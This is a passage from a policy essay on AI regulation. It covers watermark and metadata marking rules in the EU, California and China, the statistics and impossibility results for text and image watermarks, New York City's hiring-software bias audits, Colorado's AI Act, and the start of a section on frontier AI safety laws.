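These aims partly conflict. A detector that anyone can run is useful to the public, but it also lets an attacker keep altering a picture until the detector no longer recognises it.

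Under the guidelines, a solution is feasible if engineers can implement it for that type of content with "currently available technology, methods, and engineering practices". A provider need not use anything that is still in development or not yet on the market. The test is objective, so a small company cannot use its own lack of skill as an excuse. Cost also counts, but it does not exempt a provider on its own, as Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) points out. Like the EU's data protection duty, the marking duty becomes stricter when a better method reaches the market.

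The guidelines exempt source code, captions, grammar corrections and translations from marking, but not summaries. They also exempt live content in video games and virtual reality if marking is not feasible, nobody records the content and users know that AI made it. This goes further than the article's wording, because infeasibility removes the duty to mark instead of only lowering the quality of the mark. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

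### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. It was due to start in January 2026, but a 2025 amendment delayed it to August. China's rules, which four government agencies issued in March 2025, took effect that September.

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of marking duty | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for existing systems | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
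| Hidden mark | Images, audio, video and text | Images, audio and video | Metadata in all generated files |
| Visible label | Whoever uses the system professionally must label deepfakes and some published text | Provider must offer users the option | Provider must label content that could mislead the public |
| Feasibility hedge | Covers the quality of the mark | Covers how hard the mark is to remove and what it records | None for basic metadata |
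| Social media platforms | Encouraged to preserve marks | From January 2027, must look for marks and not knowingly strip them | Must look for marks and label what they find |

California's law requires the hidden mark in AI-generated content to be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as that is technically feasible. It does not cover text, which is the hardest content to mark. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must also let users add a hidden record to genuine photographs. These records may become more useful as fakes improve.

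China's rules require less of the technology and more of the people who handle the content. The only hidden mark they require is an entry in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored alongside the content. They encourage watermarks but don't require them. Platforms must check uploads. If a platform finds the metadata, it must label the post as AI-generated. If it finds none but the user says that AI made the content, the label must say that the content may be synthetic. If the platform detects other traces of AI, it must label the post as suspected AI-generated content. The rules allow for unreliable detection by not requiring every label to be definite. They also forbid anyone to maliciously delete or forge a mark, but a provider may give a user a copy without the visible label on request if it keeps a record for at least six months.

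### Marks in pictures

The simplest reliable mark is signed metadata. The leading standard, known as Content Credentials, comes from a coalition of companies that includes Adobe and Microsoft. It works roughly like this:

1. The AI system writes a short record stating that it made the picture.
2. It adds a hash of the picture to the record, of the kind that any alteration changes.
3. The company signs the record with a private key that only it holds.
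4. Anyone can later use the company's public certificate to check the signature, then recalculate the hash to see whether the picture has changed.

False alarms are very rare, because nobody can forge the signature without the key. But the record is easy to lose, because the file stores it separately from the pixels. A screenshot copies only the pixels, and many websites discard metadata when they compress an upload. Most signed metadata probably disappears in these ways, without anyone trying to hide anything.

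A watermark changes the pixels themselves. In one common method, engineers train two neural networks together. The first hides a code in the picture by changing it slightly, and the second learns to read the code after the picture has been cropped, compressed or recoloured. Such a mark can survive a screenshot. Other methods place a pattern in the random noise that an image generator starts from, and the pattern carries through to the finished picture.

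People can still remove a watermark by obscuring it with noise or by having another image generator redraw the picture, which keeps the scene but not the hidden pattern. Some attacks instead copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph. A politician caught on camera could then cite the detector's result as proof that the picture is fake.

Watermarks are also easy to remove when a company publishes its model for anyone to run. Users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, could switch off its watermark by deleting a line of code. Developers can build the mark into the model itself, which makes it harder to remove, but further training may weaken it.

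### Counting favoured words

A text watermark has to lie in the choice of words, because plain text has no pixels and loses its metadata when somebody pastes it elsewhere. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described a method that many later ones build on. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing among tokens with different probabilities. Before each choice, the watermarking software uses a secret key and the preceding token to select a list of favoured tokens from the vocabulary, then makes those tokens slightly more likely. A reader notices nothing, because the list changes at every step, but a detector with the key can rebuild the lists and count how many favoured tokens the text contains.

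Ordinary text also contains favoured tokens by chance, so the detector calculates how surprising the count is:

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

T is the number of tokens, G is the number that came from the favoured lists, and g is the share expected by chance. The fraction divides the surplus of favoured tokens by the standard deviation, which is the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

Suppose the favoured list is always half the vocabulary, so g is 0.5, and the watermark raises the share of favoured tokens to 65 percent. A watermarked text of 200 tokens then contains 130 favoured tokens on average, compared with 100 expected by chance. The surplus is 30 and the standard deviation is about 7.1, so z is about 4.2. In 50 tokens, the average surplus is 7.5 and the standard deviation is about 3.5, so z is about 2.1.

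The score grows with the square root of the text's length, so doubling the score takes four times as many tokens. The last column below shows the effect of edits that return half of the tokens to chance, lowering the favoured share to 57.5 percent.

| Tokens | z without editing | Chance that unmarked text scores as high | z after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1 | about 1 in 60 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.0 | about 1 in 740 | 1.5 |
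| 200 | 4.2 | about 1 in 90,000 | 2.1 |
| 400 | 6.0 | about 1 in a billion | 3.0 |
| 800 | 8.5 | practically zero | 4.2 |

If a university checked 10,000 honest answers of 50 tokens each and treated a score of 2.1 as proof of cheating, it would wrongly accuse about 170 students. With a threshold of 4.2, it would probably accuse none of them, but it would miss most short chatbot-written answers.

The 65 percent figure is optimistic for some kinds of writing. After "The capital of France is", only one token makes sense, and a watermark that pushed the model towards another would make the answer wrong. Recipes, legal formulas and lists of facts leave less room for a mark than an essay does. Rewording or translating any text breaks the pattern. In the method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, replacing one token also changes the list for the next, so an edit damages the watermark more than the number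 of changed words suggests.

In 2024 Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that it had tested a text watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, and that users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI also had a working text watermark but had held it back. In an OpenAI survey, nearly 30 percent of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. OpenAI also worried that people could remove the watermark by having another model reword the text. A law that binds every provider removes their fear of losing customers to an unmarked rival, but it does not stop people from removing the watermark by rewording.

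### What the impossibility results prove

It may be impossible to make a mark that nobody can remove. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls a watermark "strong" if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without significantly damaging the quality of the content. The paper proves that no such watermark exists if two assumptions hold:

- The attacker can judge whether an altered text or picture is still a good response to the original request.
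- The attacker can make small random changes that often enough preserve quality, and a long series of such changes can lead to almost any other good response.

The attacker in the proof makes a small change to the output, keeps it if the quality holds, undoes it if not, and repeats. After enough rounds, the result is close to a random pick from all the good responses to that request. A detector that rarely raises false alarms cannot flag most of those responses, because a person could have written many of them. So it will probably miss this one too. The attacker needs neither the secret key nor any knowledge of the watermarking method, and can use a weaker model than the one that produced the original. Zhang and colleagues successfully ran versions of the attack against several existing watermarks for text and images.

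The second assumption is more doubtful. If a request has only a few good answers, small changes may not lead from one to another, though such a request also leaves little room for a watermark. The proof also provides little information about how much effort an attack takes. Needing hundreds of rounds may deter a student in a hurry, at least until someone offers the attack as a free website. Many people who share synthetic pictures also don't want to remove the watermark.

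Some watermarks come with proofs that they survive limited editing. Christ and Gunn showed in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) how to build one that withstands random changes to a fixed share of the text. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' result because the proof limits how much the attacker may change. Together the results suggest that engineers can make marks take more effort to remove, but can't make them permanent, however long lawmakers give them. Without the words "as far as this is technically feasible", the requirement in Article 50(2) that marks be "robust" could therefore demand something that mathematicians have good reason to think nobody can build.

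Detecting AI text that carries no mark is harder still. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) measures the difference between human and machine writing with a number d, which is 0 if the two are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. Given one passage of each, even the best possible detector can identify the machine's with a probability of at most 1/2 + d − d²/2. If d is 0.2, the limit is 68 percent, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues replied the same year that d grows as passages get longer, so detection remains possible with enough text unless the two kinds of writing are exactly alike.

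### Two layers and 200 tokens

On 10 June 2026 independent experts, working with the Commission's AI Office, published a code of practice with instructions for meeting the law's hedged requirement. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) accepts that no single technique currently has all four qualities for most content. It therefore asks for both metadata and a watermark, since the watermark may survive when the metadata is lost.

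| Output | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Yes | Yes |
| Text in a file such as a PDF | Yes | Yes, unless very short |
| Plain text longer than 200 tokens | No, because it cannot carry any | Yes |
| Very short plain text | No | No |
| Instructions locked inside a product, such as a car's navigation system | One layer is enough | One layer is enough |

Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) interprets "very short text" as text under 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. This threshold is sensible because it exempts texts on which a watermark is nearly useless. In the example above, the score passes 4 at about 180 tokens. But the threshold doesn't guarantee that a watermark works on longer texts, because the code doesn't specify how strongly a provider must favour its chosen tokens. If those tokens made up only 57.5 percent of a text, the score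 would be 2.1 at 200 tokens and would take more than 700 tokens to reach 4.

Providers must also offer a free detector, although those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the service is costly to run. Because weak text watermarks can give misleading results, a provider may limit access to the text detector to verified experts such as journalists, researchers and schools. A reader who suspects that a chatbot wrote a product review may therefore have no way to check. Tools that detect AI content without relying on a mark are optional, because the drafters considered them too immature.

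The code lists what marks should withstand, from compression and cropping to paraphrasing, repeated translation and photographing a screen, but it sets no maximum error rate. Signatories have to show low error rates on their own internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist, and the requirements for reliability and robustness again apply only as far as is technically feasible. Britain's accuracy standards for scanning technology also rely on tests that the developer designs and runs. Under the code, though, outsiders will be able to use the free detectors for images and video and measure how often those detectors fail.

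### Making the detectors work together

A detector normally recognises only its own company's watermark. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, notes that fact-checkers must upload a picture to each AI company's detector by hand. If 20 detectors find no mark, the picture may still come from a generator that none of them covers.

For signed metadata a common standard already exists, and signatories must use it from the start. For watermarks, the code gives them until 2 February 2027 to adopt at least one of these solutions:

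- a standard connection through which other software can send a query to the right detector
- a publicly readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use
- a shared detector run by a group of signatories and open to others
- something else that works comparably well

After that, they must adopt better standards as these emerge. This is the closest the code comes to a technology-forcing deadline, since no standard for watermark detection existed when the drafters wrote it. But it is mild, because a group of companies can comply by making their existing detectors available through a single website.

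According to Freshfields, the second draft would have required a publicly readable watermark in all audio, images and video. The final code keeps this only as the signpost option, but sets a firmer date for interoperability. The drafters also dropped binding duties for companies that make AI models but not the products built on them (Slaughter and May, 2026). Article 50 places duties on providers of finished systems, so the code could hardly bind model makers too. But a small company that builds an app on someone else's model may be unable to add a good watermark itself and will depend on the model's maker.

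### What a signature is worth

On 8 July 2026 the Commission concluded that the code was adequate for showing compliance with Article 50(2), and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), this made it the only EU-wide tool with that status. Authorities will now mainly check whether signatories follow the code, and may reduce a company's fine if it did so. But following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) stresses, and national authorities can still investigate. The American wiretap law of 1994 gave telephone companies more protection, because a company that followed the industry standard automatically complied.

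The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that a company may refuse to sign the code without breaking the law. A company that refuses must show by other means that its marks are good enough, may have to compare them with the code's measures point by point, and can expect more requests for information. A provider with an unusual method can therefore defend it, but with more paperwork. The Commission could have imposed common rules on everyone if it had found the code inadequate, which gave companies a reason to help write a workable one.

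By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for those who publish AI content, according to a list from the European Commission (2026). The list has 266 signatories in total, so 56 signed both. Those that signed the section for providers include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which makes widely used image models. The list does not include Midjourney, xAI or Adobe. Adobe helped to found the coalition behind Content Credentials, so a company that has not signed may still mark its output.

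New systems had to comply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July gave systems already on the market until 2 December and also postponed the rules for high-risk AI. The extra four months applied automatically, so unlike American carmakers in 1972, companies did not have to show that they had tried to meet the original date. On the day the grace period ended, the Hungarian news site Index announced an end to "trickery with AI" in the headline of a report by Gábor (2026), *Életbe lépett az új uniós szabályozás, vége az AI-jal való trükközéseknek*. The headline was premature, because a mark required by law can still be lost once the content leaves the provider.

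### Who marks and who looks

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content and Implications under the EU AI Act* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) provides the best baseline. It examined 50 of the most widely used image-generating systems and found that only 19 (38 percent) had adequate machine-readable marking, while 18 percent had visible labels suitable for deepfakes. The Act had already passed, but its marking duty was more than a year away. The technology was available, since 19 systems used it. Most of the others had either not made the effort or relied on somebody else's model without adding a mark of their own.

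Later tests examined whether social media platforms label AI-generated content. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted more than 500 AI-generated images and videos on several large platforms. The platforms labelled only about 30 percent of them, and Google and Meta failed to label some content from their own AI tools. The same month, the Washington Post uploaded a fake video made with OpenAI's Sora, which carried Content Credentials, to eight platforms. Only YouTube indicated to viewers that the video was synthetic, and it did so in the description, where few people look. When a platform shows no label, viewers cannot tell whether it discarded the mark or kept it and ignored it.

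All these tests took place before the EU and Californian duties began, so they cannot show whether either law works, but they do show where marking fails. Even if every provider complied, a platform that labelled 30 percent of marked posts would leave viewers to guess about the rest. Partial labelling can also mislead people, who may come to assume that an unlabelled picture is genuine.

The EU has done least about this part of the problem. Under the code, providers are to ban metadata tampering in their terms of use or, for open-source systems, mention good practice in the documentation. The code only encourages platforms to keep the marks. Slaughter and May find no clear answer to who would be liable if somebody stripped a robust mark from a deepfake and spread the result. Very large platforms have a separate EU duty to reduce risks such as disinformation, which may lead them to read the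 marks. California's rules for 2027 are more direct, and China's rules already apply.

There is some evidence that the European duty changed what companies do with text. OpenAI had held back its watermark while marking was voluntary. In August 2026, as the new duty took effect, Anthropic set out how it would mark text from its Claude models (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The timing suggests that the law was the reason. The law has contributed less to the technology for marking pictures, because both Content Credentials and good image watermarks were in use before the Act passed. It will most likely spread existing methods to companies that had not adopted them, and repeating the 2025 study of 50 image generators would show whether it has.

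### A copyright rule that waited for a standard

American copyright law has contained a similar idea since 1998. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website can avoid paying damages for its users' infringements if it meets certain conditions. One is that it accommodates, and does not interfere with, "standard technical measures" that copyright owners use to identify or protect their works. A measure qualifies only if:

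- copyright owners and online services developed it by broad consensus, in an open and voluntary process involving several industries
- anyone can obtain it on reasonable terms
- it does not impose substantial costs on the services or burden their networks

In 2020 the US Copyright Office reported that nothing had qualified as a standard technical measure, and nothing is known to have qualified since. Plenty of technology for protecting copyright exists. YouTube, for example, has matched uploads against copyrighted recordings since 2007, but it developed its system privately, without the consensus that the law demands. In at least one case, Gardner v. CafePress (2014), a court considered whether a measure qualified but did not decide. A photographer had sued a website that deleted metadata from uploaded pictures, and the judge refused to rule for the website before trial because the metadata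 might count as a standard technical measure.

The condition failed because it gave online services a veto. They were protected from damages whether or not any measure existed, and agreeing to one would only have added to their duties. In 2022 two senators proposed letting the Librarian of Congress designate measures without a consensus, but Congress did not pass the bill.

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark their output even if the industry never agrees on a standard, and the Commission can write common rules if a code proves inadequate. But platforms decide whether most people ever see the result of that marking, and their position under the EU rules is much the same as it has been under American copyright law. They can help build a standard, but they lose little if nobody does.

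## Bias audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers in New York City to get a yearly bias audit of certain hiring software and publish a summary of the results. The city was the first place in the world to require this. The law does not require the auditor to determine whether the software is fair. The audit consists mostly of counting and division, so employers need no new technology to comply.

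### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers "automated employment decision tools". *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, describes them as tools that use machine learning or a similar technique and substantially assist or replace human judgement. The law applies to their use at any stage after someone applies for a job, including the first screening of CVs. Software that only searches for potential applicants is exempt.

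The agency's rules define "substantially" narrowly. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that an employer can properly say the law does not apply to it if its managers play the predominant role. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one of them needs an audit.

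The audit works like this:

1. The auditor sorts past applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.
2. If the software selects people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that it selected. If it gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample.
3. The auditor divides each group's rate by the rate of the group with the highest one. The result is the impact ratio.
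4. The employer publishes a summary with the audit's date, the source of the data, the rates and ratios, the number of applicants in each group, and the number whose sex or race is unknown.

An auditor must be impartial, must not have helped to develop or use the software, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the software's vendor. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. Employers must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the software. They do not have to offer another form of assessment unless a different law requires it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

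Local Law 144 sets no failing score, so it doesn't bar an employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.3 from using the software because of that score. Federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply. Federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination.

### How much a ratio proves

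Suppose software selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, which is below four-fifths. The ratio is the same if the software selects 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, but the evidence is far weaker because selecting one more woman would have closed the gap.

The last column below shows how often a gap at least this large, in either direction, would arise by luck if every applicant had the same 35 percent chance.

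| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Ratio with one more woman | Chance of such a gap by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.75 | 1.00 | about 81% |
| 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.75 | 0.78 | about 16% |
| 400 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 | practically zero |

Even the case with 100 applicants of each sex is only a reason to look further. The city has set no standard for statistical significance, but it lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This avoids some meaningless ratios but often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

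For software that gives scores, an audit that compares the share of each group scoring above the median can miss a disparity among high scorers. Suppose men and women have the same median score, but men's scores are spread 20 percent more widely. Half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the scores follow bell curves and the employer interviews only people above a high cut-off, about 10.6 percent of men might pass but only 6.7 percent of women. The impact ratio for interviews would then be 0.63, which the audit would not show.

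### No agreed test for "unbiased"

A legislature could have required employers to prove that their software is unbiased, but experts disagree about what that means, and some of the plausible definitions conflict. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out one such conflict in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a paper about software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. Her formula applies to any yes-or-no prediction:

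FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In hiring, the terms mean the following for each group of applicants:

- p, the base rate, is the share of applicants who would do the job well.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of selected applicants who would do it well.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of suitable applicants whom the software rejects.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the software selects.

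The formula follows from counting people. For example, two groups of 1,000 applicants might have base rates of 50 and 25 percent, and the software might have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 250 |
| Suitable applicants selected | 400 | 200 |
| Unsuitable applicants selected | 100 | 50 |
| False-positive rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 50 of 750, or about 7% |
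| Selection rate | 50% | 25% |

The employer could say that this software is fair, because suitable applicants have the same chance of being recommended in either group and its recommendations are equally reliable for both groups. But an unsuitable applicant from group A is three times as likely to be recommended as one from group B. The impact ratio for group B is 0.5, far below four-fifths. To recommend half of group B as well, the software would have to choose 500 people from a group with only 250 suitable applicants, so at least half of those recommendations would be wrong.

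More accurate software would narrow the difference in false-positive rates, but it would not remove the gap in selection rates unless the same share of each group were qualified. If 50 percent of one group and 25 percent of the other are qualified, perfect software would select applicants at those rates. Employers rarely know what share of each group is qualified, because they do not see how rejected applicants would have performed, and their records of good performance may reflect managers' prejudices. Someone who distrusts those records has reason to prefer equal selection rates, while someone who thinks they measure real differences in skill will care more about equal accuracy.

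American discrimination law lets an employer defend a disparity by showing that its selection method is job-related. An audit under New York City's Local Law 144 does not examine whether the method is job-related, and it does not cover age, disability or pregnancy. Because the city asks only for ratios, any employer with the data can comply, but the results cannot settle whether the software discriminates.

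### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as if they were looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Eleven employers had published both. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of less-qualified workers.

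Outsiders cannot tell why an employer has no report, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The employer may not use such software, or may have decided that a human decision carries more weight. It may have sent its notice by email. It may also have ignored the law, or paid for an audit and kept the result private. Wright and colleagues therefore do not call these employers violators. The researchers could count the employers that complied, but nobody knows how many were required to.

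The researchers also wrote to employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such software, but not for jobs in New York City. Another employer in the study had published an audit with a long disclaimer saying the law did not cover its tool.

An employer that publishes an audit may also be worse off than one that does not, because a rejected applicant can use a low ratio in a discrimination lawsuit. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost much more. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, and they suspect that employers mostly publish favourable results. They cite interviews by Groves and colleagues in which auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post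 it. These accounts are hard to check, but they are consistent with employers' incentive to withhold low ratios.

### What the published audits contain

A larger collection of audits is less favorable to the software. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours gathering every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because each audit can contain more than 20 ratios. All the low ratios came from comparing racial groups or combinations of race and sex, and none from comparing men with women.

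Missing information was the bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The city forbids auditors to infer race or sex with software, so they leave these applicants out of the calculation.

Missing race data can greatly change an audit's results. Suppose an audit lists 100 Black applicants, of whom 40 passed, and the most successful group has a pass rate of 45 percent. The reported ratio is 0.89. Another 100 applicants did not state their race. If they were all Black and all failed, the true pass rate for Black applicants would be 20 percent and the ratio 0.44. If they were all Black and all passed, the ratio would be 1.56. Gerchick and colleagues ran this calculation on real audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants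 are unlikely to belong to a single group. If the missing applicants are assumed to divide among groups in the same way as the known applicants, the figure falls to 28 percent.

The law allows audits to use "test data" instead of real applicants' data when an employer has too few records, and the city has set no requirements for it. About 16 percent of the reports used test data, and at least one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores favour no group in the long run, so an audit of them is likely to show little bias whatever the software does.

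Employers may also pool their data with data from other companies that use the same tool. An employer that has never used the tool can rely on an audit that includes none of its own applicants. Employers may set very different cut-off scores, but readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit.

Even so, some companies presented the audits as proof that the tools were unbiased. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor marked tools as "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit that this firm had marked as failed.

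### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reported that New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 had been "ineffective." City officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

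The city knew about the 32 companies because they had all published audits. The comparison therefore shows that officials missed faults in published documents, but it does not measure how many employers failed to publish a required audit.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. An applicant who never receives a notice has little reason to suspect that software rejected them, and complaining was difficult too. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's public hotline, 75 percent of their calls about hiring software never reached the right agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

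The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violators proactively, or to pursue every potential violation the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account of the main findings matches DLA Piper's.

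The city has since taken a tougher line on business in general. Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the enforcement agency in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased its budget and staff. In a speech that autumn, Levine outlined an AI strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But most of the agency's early work has concerned prices and subscriptions, and no fine under Local Law 144 is publicly known.

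### The case for imperfect audits

Supporters of audit laws argue that the first such law should be judged partly by what it makes possible later. Before 2023, the public had almost no figures on how hiring software treated different groups. Researchers now have a public dataset of 116 audits, and at least 11 firms have experience conducting them. Wright and colleagues strongly criticize the law's design, but they think it can lead employers to measure what their software does and ask whether they need it. The company's decision to stop using such software for New York jobs is some evidence of this, though its human recruiters may be no fairer.

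The law has added to knowledge, but it is less clear that it is building a good auditing profession. The employer or vendor normally chooses and pays the auditor, nobody licenses auditors, and clients can suppress bad results at little risk. The law might therefore produce many auditors who are skilled at writing acceptable reports.

Several improvements would need no new technology. Gerchick and colleagues propose a central public archive for audits, a standard format, and a ban on overwriting old audits, which some employers have done. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any software that ranks or scores applicants, regardless of how much weight employers say they give the results. That would end most disputes about who has to comply.

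They also suggest a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. A minimum would give the law a result to enforce, but setting one would require legislators to choose between the definitions of fairness. The software in the example above is equally accurate for both groups but would fail a minimum of 0.8. Legislators may reasonably decide that equal access to jobs matters more than equal accuracy, but they would have to state that choice explicitly.

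Nobody yet knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, because the law never required consistent measurement of hiring outcomes before and after it took effect. Some employers have produced documents of little value, apparently just to meet the requirement, and many have produced none.

### Colorado's reasonable-care clause

Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, tried to regulate the discrimination itself. It would have required companies to use "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in hiring, lending, housing and other important decisions. A company that met the Act's detailed requirements would have been presumed to have used reasonable care, though the state's attorney general could have rebutted that presumption with evidence. For a company using the software, the requirements included yearly impact assessments and a risk-management programme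 that was reasonable in light of a recognised framework, such as the one published by NIST, the US measurement agency.

This was a weaker form of effort safe harbour, since following a framework helped a company's case but did not guarantee that it would win. It also let legislators avoid choosing a fairness measure. But such frameworks mainly describe how to identify and manage risks, so two companies could follow the same one carefully, choose conflicting fairness measures and both claim the presumption.

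The Colorado AI Act never took effect. Legislators first postponed it from February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The AI company xAI then sued to block it, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce it while the court considered the request. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. When he signed the original, Polis had complained of a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also cites pressure on the state from the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own rules.

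The new law drops the duty of care, the risk-management programme and the impact assessments. From 1 January 2027, unless a court blocks it, companies will have to:

- tell people that software will materially influence an important decision about them
- explain an unfavourable decision, and the software's part in it, within 30 days
- let people correct inaccurate data about them
- offer a review by a trained person with the power to change the decision, to the extent that this is commercially reasonable

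All of this is feasible today. The law also covers more software than New York's, because it applies whenever the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, even if a manager's opinion counts for more. A rejected applicant may benefit more from an explanation and a second look than from a table of ratios. But an individual explanation cannot reveal that the software rejects one group twice as often as another, and the new law doesn't require anyone to check for such a gap. Existing discrimination law still applies, but someone would have to discover the pattern and sue.

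### The EU waits for its standards

The EU's AI Act classifies most hiring software as "high-risk". Providers must examine their data for bias that could lead to discrimination, take steps to reduce it, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. As with other EU product rules, technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply. These requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the standards were late.

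The amending regulation that gave existing AI systems more time to mark their output also postponed these duties, six days before the deadline. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including most hiring software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other safety rules. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines before the duties applied.

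Companies complained, fairly, that without standards a provider would have had to guess what an adequate bias check looked like and risk large fines if it guessed wrong. But the delay also rewards slow work on standards, in which the industry takes part. The European Commission originally proposed that the duties begin once the standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes that the adopted text sets fixed dates instead. The duties will therefore begin even if the standards are late again, unless lawmakers postpone them again.

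The same regulation may ease one problem that undermined the New York audits. A company cannot test for racial bias without knowing people's race, and EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of that data. The amendment widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Applicants may still decline to disclose their race.

Standards can specify which groups to compare, how much data to collect and what records to keep, but they cannot reconcile the conflicting measures of fairness. Picking one measure for each kind of decision is more a political choice than a technical one. Unless the standards bodies make that choice, every provider of hiring software will still have to pick its own measure in December 2027.

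## Safety duties for frontier AI developers

New York City's hiring law requires audits but sets no pass mark. Laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, also lack one. These laws are meant to prevent disasters, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, but experts have no agreed way to measure how likely such disasters are.

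California's SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already apply, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require developers to explain or show how they manage the risks from their models and to report serious incidents, but none sets a level of safety that a model must reach.

### Why a clean test proves little

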